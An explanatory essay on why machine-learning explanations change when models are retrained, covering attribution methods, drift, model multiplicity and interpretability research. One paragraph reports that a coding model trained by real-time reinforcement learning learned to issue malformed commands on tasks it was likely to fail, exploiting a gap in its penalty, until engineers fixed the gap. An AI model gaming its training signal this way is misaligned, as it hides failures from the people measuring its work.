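# Explaining machine-learning models that change when they are retrained

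## What a model learns, what retraining changes and what an explanation is

A machine-learning model is a program that turns inputs, such as a loan applicant's income, into an output, such as a credit score, using a rule that a computer has fitted to past examples. Banks use these models to score borrowers, and hospitals use them to estimate risk. The large language models behind chatbots are also machine-learning models. In most models, nobody can tell what the rule is by inspecting it, so developers, regulators and customers depend on explanations, which are short accounts of why a model gave a particular output. US credit law, for example, requires lenders to give reasons when they turn an applicant down.

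Many models also change after they go into use, because their operators retrain them. Each retraining produces a new version, which is one trained state of the model with fixed parameters. The new version may reach its decisions by a different rule, so an explanation that was right for the old version can be wrong for the new one. The same is true of an audit for discrimination or advice to a refused customer. A loan model small enough to work out by hand shows how this happens.

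### A loan model with two weights

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income, measured in tens of thousands of dollars, and on credit history, rated from 0 to 10. Version 1 of its model computes 2 × income + 1 × history, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 12. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the model's weights, the simplest kind of parameter. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and a history rating of 3 scores 2 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 11, so the lender refuses her.

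A feature attribution explains the refusal by giving each input a number for how much it contributed, compared with a baseline. Here the baseline is the average applicant, who has an income of 5 and a history of 4 and scores 14. The refused applicant scores 3 points less. Income accounts for 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 and history for 1 × (3 − 4) = −1, so income is the main reason. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used attribution method. For a linear model with independent inputs, SHAP reduces to the calculation above, which multiplies each input's weight by its difference from the average. The calculation is more complicated for more complicated models, but the attributions still add up to the difference between this output and the average one.

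US credit rules contain nearly the same arithmetic. As Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, recount, the official commentary suggests that a lender find the factors on which an applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants. It also allows a comparison with people who only just passed. Suppose those people average an income of 4 and a history of 4. Against them the refused applicant loses nothing on income and 1 point on history, so history becomes the main reason, although the model is exactly the same. (Whether lenders really use either method is unclear, Barocas and colleagues add.)

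A counterfactual explanation instead describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. With an income of 4.5, the applicant would have scored 9 + 3 = 12, enough for approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this form of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a borrower refused a loan at an income of £30,000 would have got it at £45,000. Ideally, they want the smallest change that produces the other outcome, but comparing changes to different inputs requires a common scale. A history of 4 would also have brought the applicant to 12, and it is not obvious whether half a point of income is a smaller change than a whole point of history. Barocas and colleagues imagine two competing lenders, one whose data equate a year in the same job with $5,000 of income and one whose data equate it with $10,000.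 These lenders could give the same person different explanations.

Recourse is a counterfactual that a lender offers as advice on how to get a better decision. An attribution shows what counted against the applicant, whether or not she can change it. The two may well point to different inputs. In this application, history counted most against her when compared with people who only just passed, but a raise might be the quicker way for her to get approved.

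### The same applicant after retraining

A year later the lender retrains the model on newer loans. Version 2 computes 1 × income + 2 × history, and the pass mark is still 12. The applicant has followed the lender's advice and raised her income to 4.5. She now scores 4.5 + 6 = 10.5, and the lender refuses her again.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score computed | 2 × income + history | income + 2 × history |
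| First application (income 4, history 3) | 11, refused | 10, refused |
| Average applicant (income 5, history 4) | 14 | 13 |
| Attribution to income | −2 | −1 |
| Attribution to history | −1 | −2 |
| After the raise (income 4.5, history 3) | 12, approved | 10.5, refused |

History is now the main reason, and income alone would have to reach 6 to make up for it. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) starts with a similar example, in which a low salary is the main reason for a refusal until an update makes it the credit score. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, coined the term "unfortunate counterfactual event" for cases where someone carries out the recommended change and a retrained model returns the old outcome anyway. The lender's advice was correct when it was given. A history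 of 4 would have passed under both versions of the model, and methods for robust recourse search for advice that still works after retraining.

Real models get their weights from data. Training typically starts from random weights, compares the model's outputs with known outcomes, such as whether past borrowers repaid, and repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Even the modest networks that Meyer and colleagues tested, with five layers of 50 units each, have about 11,000 weights for a loan dataset with 23 inputs. Large language models have billions, and the largest have trillions. Anyone can compare two versions of the toy model at a glance, but comparing two versions of a network with 11,000 weights requires explanations. *Delta-Audit* (2025) subtracts the old version's attributions from the new one's, which for the refused applicant gives +1 for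 income and −1 for history.

### How operators retrain

Training from scratch discards the old weights and fits new ones. The developer still has to choose the data, and *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes a sliding window, which keeps only the newest records, from retraining on the full history. The choice could matter a lot for a lender, because a short window can leave the weights based mostly on a couple of unusual years.

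Fine-tuning starts from the old version's weights and continues training on new data. It usually takes less computation than training from scratch, but it can cause forgetting, the loss of older patterns that the new data do not repeat. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* that forgetting can also be desirable when the new data contradict an old pattern.

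Online updating adjusts a model's weights after every new case whose outcome is known, so, strictly speaking, each case creates a new version. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) used 3,933 simulated runs to compare this with the common practice of freezing a model between retrainings. With online updating, no retraining schedule beat never retraining by a practically significant margin. When the model was frozen between retrainings, accuracy after a change in the data varied by 15 to 55 percentage points depending on the schedule. The simulations used a simple linear model that received each true outcome immediately. A lender may wait years to find out whether a loan defaults, so the result for online updating probably doesn't apply well to credit.

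Some language models are already updated almost continuously. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the software company Cursor collects users' responses to its coding model, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests, and can release a new version every five hours. This process has also taught the model rules that nobody intended. At one stage the training data left out attempts in which the model issued a malformed command to another program. Those attempts carried no penalty, so the model learned to issue malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor's engineers fixed this by counting such commands as failures.

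It is hard to say how typical these retraining practices are. In DataTalks.Club's *Machine Learning & MLOps*, a 2025–2026 survey of an online community of practitioners, 48% of respondents did not retrain their deployed models, 28% retrained when performance dropped, 20% retrained on a schedule and 4% updated continuously. These figures are rough, because the published results omit the overall sample size and one question received only 12 answers. Barocas and colleagues describe retraining as routine in credit.

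### Why operators retrain

The usual reason is that the world has changed since the training data were collected, which can happen in two ways. Data drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, while P(Y | X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs, stays the same. For example, poorer people start to apply for loans, but a person with a given income and history is as likely to repay as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), as when a recession makes people with the same income and history default more often. Terminology varies, and Cossu and colleagues call data drift "virtual drift" and concept drift "real drift", and use "concept drift" for both. The two often occur together. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of card fraud, where customers' spending shifts over the holidays while fraudsters change their tactics.

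Concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, is a stronger reason to retrain than a change in the inputs alone. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) simulated streams of 20,000 cases with a change halfway through. Where the relation changed, retraining raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862 in one type of stream and from 0.867 to 0.917 in another. Where only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labelled cases and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. Similarly, in a real set of 590,000 card transactions, Dasari found that 190 of 428 inputs had clearly shifted without any consistent loss of performance.

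Data drift can make an update necessary even when the true relation has not changed. Cossu and colleagues describe this case, in which the inputs move into a region that the training data covered thinly and where the model had only roughly approximated the right rule. In Oda's simulation the old model was still correct for the new inputs, so the result does not show that operators can ignore data drift.

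Data drift can change an explanation even without retraining. If the average applicant's income falls from 5 to 4.2 and the lender updates its point of comparison, the income attribution under version 1 shrinks to 2 × (4 − 4.2) = −0.4, so history, still at −1, becomes the main reason.

Operators also retrain models to correct errors in old records or to add products that the model has never seen. Barocas and colleagues mention that lenders' explanations may themselves lead borrowers to change their behaviour en masse, which shifts the data and forces a retraining. Operators hold back because retraining takes computing, staff time and the cleaning of new data, and because deploying any new version adds risk, according to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025).

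### Fidelity and stability

Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. The explanation "Income was the main reason", measured against the average applicant, is faithful to version 1 but not to version 2. Fidelity is much harder to establish with a real model. Some tests delete the inputs that an explanation singles out and check how far the model's score falls. Others keep only those inputs and check whether the score stays about the same. Still others change the inputs slightly and check whether the attributions predict the result. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They trace the disagreement to gaps in the general definition, which doesn't specify, among other things,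 exactly what an explanation claims about the model or which comparisons are relevant to that claim. Interpreting a fidelity score therefore requires knowing which test produced it.

Explanation stability is how little an explanation changes when the operator retrains the model. Meyer and colleagues reserve "stability" for cases where the model changes and use "robustness" where it stays fixed, whereas *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) measures stability over repeated runs of one explanation method on one model. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) express stability as an index, 1 / (1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the explanations before and after a change. The loan applicant's attributions move from (−2, −1) to (−1, −2), a straight-line distance of √2, or about 1.41. This gives an index of 0.41, where 1 would mean the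 attributions had not changed.

A result of 0.41 is not necessarily bad, because the weights did swap and an attribution that stayed the same would have misdescribed version 2. Lundberg and Lee include a related requirement among the defining properties of their method. If a model changes so that an input contributes more, whatever the other inputs are, that input's attribution must not go down. Perfect stability is also easy to get. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) notes that a method which returns the same explanation for every case, however wrong, scores perfectly. That remark concerns neighbouring cases under one model, but it applies equally to successive versions. A lender who gave "income" as the reason for every refusal, year after year, would score perfectly on stability even though the explanation was wrong for version 2.

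Sengupta and colleagues accept that stability cannot replace faithfulness, and they ask for stability only where an update leaves the model's predictions nearly unchanged. This restriction is sensible, but it does not settle every case. For example, both versions of the loan model refuse the first application, by 1 point and 2 points respectively, but for different main reasons.

### Bias

"Bias" here means systematically disadvantaging a group in a way the task does not justify. Suppose recent immigrants repay just as reliably as other people with the same income, but have a credit history of 3 instead of 4 only because they have had less time to build one. At an income of 4.5, version 1 gives the immigrants a score of 12 and the others 13, and the lender approves both. Version 2 gives the immigrants 10.5 and the others 12.5, and the lender refuses only the immigrants.

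The disadvantage is systematic because it falls on the whole group rather than one unlucky applicant. It is unjustified because the task is to predict repayment, and the immigrants repay equally well. If they defaulted more often, by as much as their lower scores imply, the gap would not count as bias in this sense, though people might still object to it on other grounds. Neither version of the model has an input for immigration. Retraining doubled the gap in scores, which was 1 point under version 1. An auditor who compared approvals at this income under version 1 would have found no difference between the groups, because the gap did not yet change any decision.

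## Why developers cannot read the learned patterns directly

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), gave three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its decisions. Companies and governments keep some algorithms secret. Most people lack the technical skill to read an algorithm, even a published one. And learning algorithms build rules that reduce error on the training data, whether or not a person could follow them. In one of Burrell's examples, a small neural network learns to recognise handwritten digits, but its internal units do not correspond to features a person would look for, such as a bar or a closed loop.

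A regulator can deal with secrecy by making a lender show its model to an auditor, and an applicant who lacks the skill to read the model can get help from an expert. Neither measure is enough when the difficulty comes from how the algorithm works, because the lender's own engineers face it too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has written that outsiders are often surprised and alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work.

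### Many weights, and inputs that interact

The two-weight loan model is easy to read because each weight has the same effect for everyone. Under version 1, an extra $10,000 of income adds 2 points to any applicant's score. A neural network has layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. It then passes the result to the next layer. A weight therefore has no effect on an applicant's score when its neuron outputs zero for that applicant. For other applicants, the weights in later layers determine whether it raises or lowers the score.

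Comparing two networks weight by weight doesn't work well either. If someone rearranges the neurons in a layer and keeps each one's connections, the network computes the same scores. A layer of 50 neurons, the size used in the loan networks that Meyer and colleagues tested, has about 3 × 10<sup>64</sup> arrangements. Two versions trained from scratch could differ in nearly every weight and still apply the same rule.

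Inputs can also interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose a bank's fraud model uses two inputs, whether a card payment is made abroad and whether the customer's phone is abroad. It flags the payment when exactly one is abroad, since a customer whose card and phone are both abroad is probably travelling. If 1 means abroad and 0 means at home, with the payment listed first, the model outputs 1 (flagged) for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (1, 1) and (0, 0). For simplicity, assume all four cases are equally common.

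Whether a foreign payment raises or lowers this model's output depends on where the phone is. That rule is short enough to write down, but a model with 23 inputs has 253 pairs that might interact in this way, and 1,771 groups of three.

### How attribution methods work

Gradients require the least computation of any feature attribution for a neural network. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The software runs a case through the network, then works backwards from the output, multiplying the rates of change at each layer until it has one number per input. Training uses the same procedure to find the gradient for each weight. For version 1 of the loan model, the gradients are 2 for income and 1 for history for every applicant. Some methods multiply the gradients by the inputs, which gives the refused applicant 8 for income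 and 3 for history.

A gradient measures only the effect of small changes. If the lender's model gave no extra points for income above $80,000, an applicant earning $90,000 would have an income gradient of zero, even if most of her score came from income. Integrated gradients, a later method, addresses this by averaging the gradients along a path from a baseline to the applicant's actual data, so its result depends on the choice of baseline.

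Interactions between inputs are still a problem for gradients. One smooth formula that reproduces the fraud rule is a + b − 2ab, where a is the payment's location and b is the phone's, each coded 0 for home and 1 for abroad. Its slope with respect to a is 1 − 2b, which is +1 when the phone is at home and −1 when it is abroad. An analyst who sees the gradient for a single payment sees only one of these values and can't tell from it that the slope depends on the phone's location.

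LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), doesn't need access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as the attributions.

For the flagged payment (1, 0), suppose the original case gets a weight of 1, a copy with one input changed gets ½ and the copy with both changed gets ¼. The best-fitting linear model predicts 0.78 for the original case and 0.33 less for each changed input. It predicts 0.11 for the copy with both inputs changed, but the fraud model outputs 1. If all four cases get equal weight instead, both attributions are zero. The attributions therefore depend heavily on how wide a neighbourhood the analyst chooses, and a linear model cannot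 represent the interaction at any width. Because LIME usually draws its copies at random, two runs on the same case can also give different attributions.

A surrogate is a simple model that stands in for a complicated one. In their paper on *REASONX*, an explanation tool that reasons about decision trees, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) distinguish local surrogates, such as LIME's, which approximate the model near one case, from global surrogates, which approximate the whole model. They note that conclusions about either kind of surrogate apply to the original model only if the surrogate's fidelity is high enough.

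SHAP starts from the average output and reveals the inputs one at a time. For the fraud model the average is 0.5. Revealing that the payment is abroad leaves the expected output at 0.5, since the phone is equally likely to be in either place. Revealing that the phone is at home then raises it to 1. In this order the payment's location gets 0 and the phone's gets 0.5. In the opposite order the numbers swap, and SHAP averages the two orders, so each input gets +0.25. For (1, 1) the output ends at 0, and each input gets −0.25. These averages are called Shapley values, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who devised them to divide a payoff among players.

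A foreign payment therefore gets +0.25 in one case and −0.25 in another, and a developer cannot tell from either number that the model flags payments when exactly one input is 1. A different rule can produce the same explanation. For example, the retrained model might compute (1 + a − b) / 2, which treats a foreign payment as suspicious and a foreign phone as reassuring, with no interaction between the two.

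| Payment, phone | Output, old rule | Attributions, old rule | Output, new rule | Attributions, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad, home (1, 0) | 1 | +0.25, +0.25 | 1 | +0.25, +0.25 |
| Abroad, abroad (1, 1) | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25, −0.25 |
| Home, abroad (0, 1) | 1 | +0.25, +0.25 | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| Home, home (0, 0) | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25, +0.25 |

For the payment in the top row, both the output and the explanation are the same before and after the update. An auditor who subtracted the old attributions from the new ones would get zero, even though the rule had changed. Under the new rule, a payment at home with the phone abroad fell from the highest possible score to the lowest. The auditor could detect this by checking all four cases, but a model with 23 yes-or-no inputs has about 8.4 million cases.

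An extension of SHAP reports the interaction between each pair of inputs separately. It would assign the whole +0.5 in the top row to the pair under the old rule and nothing to the pair under the new rule, so its output distinguishes the two rules. However, the explanation is longer, with up to 253 extra numbers for a model with 23 inputs, and interactions among three or more inputs are still merged into the totals.

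SHAP also has to fill in values for the inputs it treats as unknown. Many implementations take these from other people's records without regard to the known inputs, which can create cases that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history. The attribution then depends partly on the model's output for such cases. Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because 23 inputs have 8.4 million possible combinations of known and unknown, so for many models the software estimates the attributions from a sample.

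*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing because their weights are still random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found that a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. An untrained network is an obvious alternative to include. The paper also stresses identifiability, which is whether the evidence could single out one explanation, as the attributions for (1, 0) in the fraud example could not.

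### Concepts spread over many neurons

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the network's internal parts instead of summarising its behaviour from outside. This would be easiest if each neuron stood for one concept, because an auditor could then find, say, the neuron that responds to signs of foreign birth. But early studies found many "polysemantic" neurons, which seemed to respond to unrelated things. One in an image model reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

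The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. When few features were active at once, a network with two internal dimensions could store five features as directions 72 degrees apart. Each active feature produces a false signal of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) for its neighbours, which is weak enough for a threshold to filter out. If both of a feature's neighbours are active at once, the false signal doubles to 0.62, so the scheme works only when features rarely coincide.

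*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. For example, two neurons could store two concepts, one as the sum of their activity and the other as the difference. Both neurons would respond to both concepts, even though the network stored no more concepts than it has neurons. Still, because of superposition, much of the field stopped studying neurons and began training sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a model's activity into a larger set of features.

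In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the early evidence. Cammarata had helped to find the original example of superposition, in which an image model's car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. A re-examination found that no later neuron used the combination that was supposed to hide the car feature. Cammarata also retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural features. In the last layer, where researchers had once found almost no interpretable neurons, 99–100% were easy to interpret.

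Language models gave a similar result. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. By contrast, a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure.

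The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, and they depend heavily on what counts as one function. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one concept with offshoots, but someone who saw only the end result might reasonably count two. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activity and the definition of "one thing".

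Other studies support this with different measures. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of another Qwen model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A second model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and the researchers, who include Cammarata, accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

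Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model activates on text about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts look unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

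Facts are spread across neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, although most of the neurons involved represented related concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

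The case against interpreting individual neurons is clearly weaker than it was in 2023, but superposition may still occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the running set of values that every layer of a language model reads and adds to. Linsefors argues that compression is more necessary there, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe how passing many features through the same stream can create a large weight between two features that never occur together in real text. Someone reading the weights would wrongly conclude that one feature affects the other.

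A related assumption, that each concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, is also doubtful. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found one direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly the experimenter adds it. A label that named one of these tasks would be wrong at the strengths that produce the other three.

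The number of neurons is another obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the 2.9% increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each token (a word or piece of a word). Even if each neuron had a perfect one-line description, nobody could read 286,000 lines to explain one word. An auditor would need to know which neurons matter to the question and how they combine, so the problem of interactions also arises inside the model.

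These studies used models whose weights are public. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders cannot tell whether the methods also work on leading companies' unpublished architectures. Here the secrecy Burrell described makes the technical problem worse.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted its main focus from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely,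 while tools that translate internal activity into text had become useful for monitoring. The team does not yet consider those tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool, which learns to write text from which a second model can reconstruct the original activity. Its training does not directly reward faithful explanations, although independent checks supported those presented as case studies.

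Lindsey's reasons are largely practical, so the shift does not show that Cammarata is wrong about neurons. It does suggest that understanding a model's parts has not yet let developers understand the whole model. Even a full account would cover only one version of the model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that studying a finished model can reveal what it computes but not why training produced that computation. Without knowing why, a developer has little basis for predicting what the next round of training will change.

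### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders, courts and hospitals should avoid the problem by using models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of people is wrong for the other 10%, and a refused applicant cannot tell which group she is in.

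Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. For records with meaningful inputs, such as income or number of past offences, the difference in accuracy is often negligible once developers have prepared the data well. In the best-known example, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend and that may draw on more than 130 factors. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Everyone can see what this model does and object to it, for instance because it treats young men differently from young women.

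The argument is strongest for tables of records. It is of little use to someone who needs a chatbot, because no readable model writes fluent text. Finding the most accurate small set of rules can also be a hard computational problem, and a company that sells a secret formula may not want customers to know that three rules would be enough. Rudin acknowledges both difficulties and proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists.

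Readable models can also become unreadable as they grow. A decision tree consists of questions, such as whether income exceeds some amount, and each answer leads to another question or a final decision. State and colleagues describe trees as transparent "unless their size is large", and a tree that is 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have more than a million paths to a decision.

Even a small model may help people less than one would hope. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes. The participants were lay people pricing apartments, so a trained loan officer or auditor might do better.

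None of these objections concerns retraining, but even a readable model's rules can change when it is retrained. In a test of REASONX, State and colleagues trained two small decision trees on two halves of one income dataset. Both trees were easy to read, but their rules differed because each half contained different people.

Because decision trees are readable, they can be compared exactly. REASONX turns every path through a tree into a set of inequalities, such as "income above 4 and history at most 3". It can then solve these inequalities to find the cases for which two trees give different outcomes. The two income trees gave different outcomes within a narrow band of capital gain, the profit from selling assets. In an invented example, if one tree's cutoff were $5,000 and the other's $5,200, only people with gains between those amounts could get a different decision.

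Comparing two versions of a small decision tree covers every possible person, including people absent from the data, whereas comparing SHAP values covers only the cases an auditor checks. A lender that used small trees could therefore list, before each release, which refusals and reasons the update would change. A lender with a neural network could fit a surrogate tree to each version and compare those, but any difference it found might come from errors in the surrogates rather than changes in the network.

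## Why equally accurate versions give different reasons

State and colleagues compared two income trees trained on different people's records, but two versions of a model can also differ when a lender trains both on the same records. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights, the order in which the program processes the records and, in many networks, which neurons it switches off at each step (a technique called dropout). A number called the random seed determines these choices. If the lender changes only the seed, the new version will usually be about as accurate as the old one, but the main reason for refusing an applicant may be different.

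### Many models that fit equally well

Model multiplicity means that many models fit the same data equally well but work differently inside. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. A Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error. If the best model is wrong in 14% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 15% of cases.

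Nobody can list the whole set for a neural network, so Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks and kept those close to the best. On a standard collection of small photographs, the networks were all about 86% accurate, with a standard deviation of half a point or less. Yet for up to about half of the test photographs, at least two networks gave different labels. (One dissenting network is enough to count here, so two networks picked at random would agree much more often.)

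In experiments that varied one source of randomness at a time, the starting weights changed the predictions and attributions of networks trained on tables of records more than the order of the records or dropout did. Varying the starting weights also tended to produce the smallest Rashomon sets (sets of near-best models), because accuracy varied more. The number of near-best models is therefore a poor guide to how much their reasons differ.

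D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure for producing models underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data kept back from training. In their simplest example, an epidemic, infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.4 with D = 5 both give growth of 0.2 per day. But in the standard model the epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and 15% in the second. More early case counts would do little to distinguish the two cases, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would help.

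### Two inputs with almost the same information

Something similar happens when two of a model's inputs are closely correlated. Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, from recent payslips and from the last tax return, and the two figures have a correlation of 0.99. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average, and the true score is 1 × payslip income + 1 × tax-return income, plus noise that no model can predict.

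The records determine the sum of the two weights quite precisely. But weights of 2 and 0 would give nearly everyone the same score as weights of 1 and 1, because nearly everyone's two incomes are almost equal. Only the small differences between the two incomes show how to divide that sum between the weights.

In ordinary linear regression with n records and noise of variance σ², the variance of each weight is about σ²/n × 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two inputs. At ρ = 0.99, the last factor, known as the variance inflation factor, is about 50. The variance of the sum of the two weights is σ²/n × 2/(1 + ρ), which at the same correlation is almost exactly σ²/n. With 400 records and a noise standard deviation of 3, the typical error is about 1.06 for each weight but only 0.15 for their sum.

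If the lender retrains on 400 new applicants from the same population, weights of 1.8 and 0.2 could easily become 0.2 and 1.8. Both versions would have an average squared error of about 9.01, compared with 9.00 for the true weights, so an ordinary accuracy test could not distinguish the two versions.

Exact linear regression gives the same weights every time it runs on the same records, so the weights in that example change only with new applicants. Gradual training can give different weights even on the same records. A program that starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps corrects the sum of the two weights (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) = 199 times as fast as it corrects their difference. When it has removed 99% of the error in the sum, about 98% of the error in the difference remains. The table shows two runs with different random seeds on the same records, for which the best weights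 are exactly 1 and 1. In each pair, the weight for payslip income comes first.

| | Seed A | Seed B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 1.2 |
| Weights when training stops | 1.39, 0.61 | 0.61, 1.39 |
| Score of an applicant 1 below average on both | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Her attributions | −1.39, −0.61 | −0.61, −1.39 |
| Score of an applicant 2 below average on payslips, average on tax return | −2.78 | −1.22 |

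The first applicant gets the same score from both versions, but the main reason for it changes from payslip income to tax-return income. The second applicant might have lost much of her pay since her last tax return. The training data included hardly anyone like her, and the two versions treat her quite differently.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in real genetic data. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that researchers group them and use one variant from each group to predict a trait. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, nearly all of them using a randomly chosen variant from each group. The predictors did about equally well on British participants in a large health study, but their performance varied far more on participants whom the researchers classed as non-British. A predictor's performance on one population was only weakly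 correlated with its performance on the other (a rank correlation of 0.135).

### Same decisions, different gradients

Models can also agree on decisions and differ in their explanations for reasons other than correlated inputs. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that two models can make the same decision in every case and still have entirely different gradients almost everywhere. This matters because many attribution methods for neural networks use gradients.

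Their proof starts with any model that approves or refuses people and an unrelated function of the same inputs. It adds a constant to the function wherever the model approves, to make it positive, and subtracts a constant wherever the model refuses, to make it negative. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change the function's gradients, so the result is a new model with the old decisions and the unrelated function's gradients, except in a narrow band around the boundary between approval and refusal.

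For instance, suppose one lender's score is income − 5, and the lender approves anyone with a positive score. Another lender's score is history + 1 for people with incomes above 5 and history − 11 for everyone else, with a steep slope joining the two at the cutoff. Since credit history runs from 0 to 10, the second score is positive for exactly the same people. The gradient attributes the first lender's decisions entirely to income and nearly all of the second lender's to credit history, even though income alone determines who is approved in both cases.

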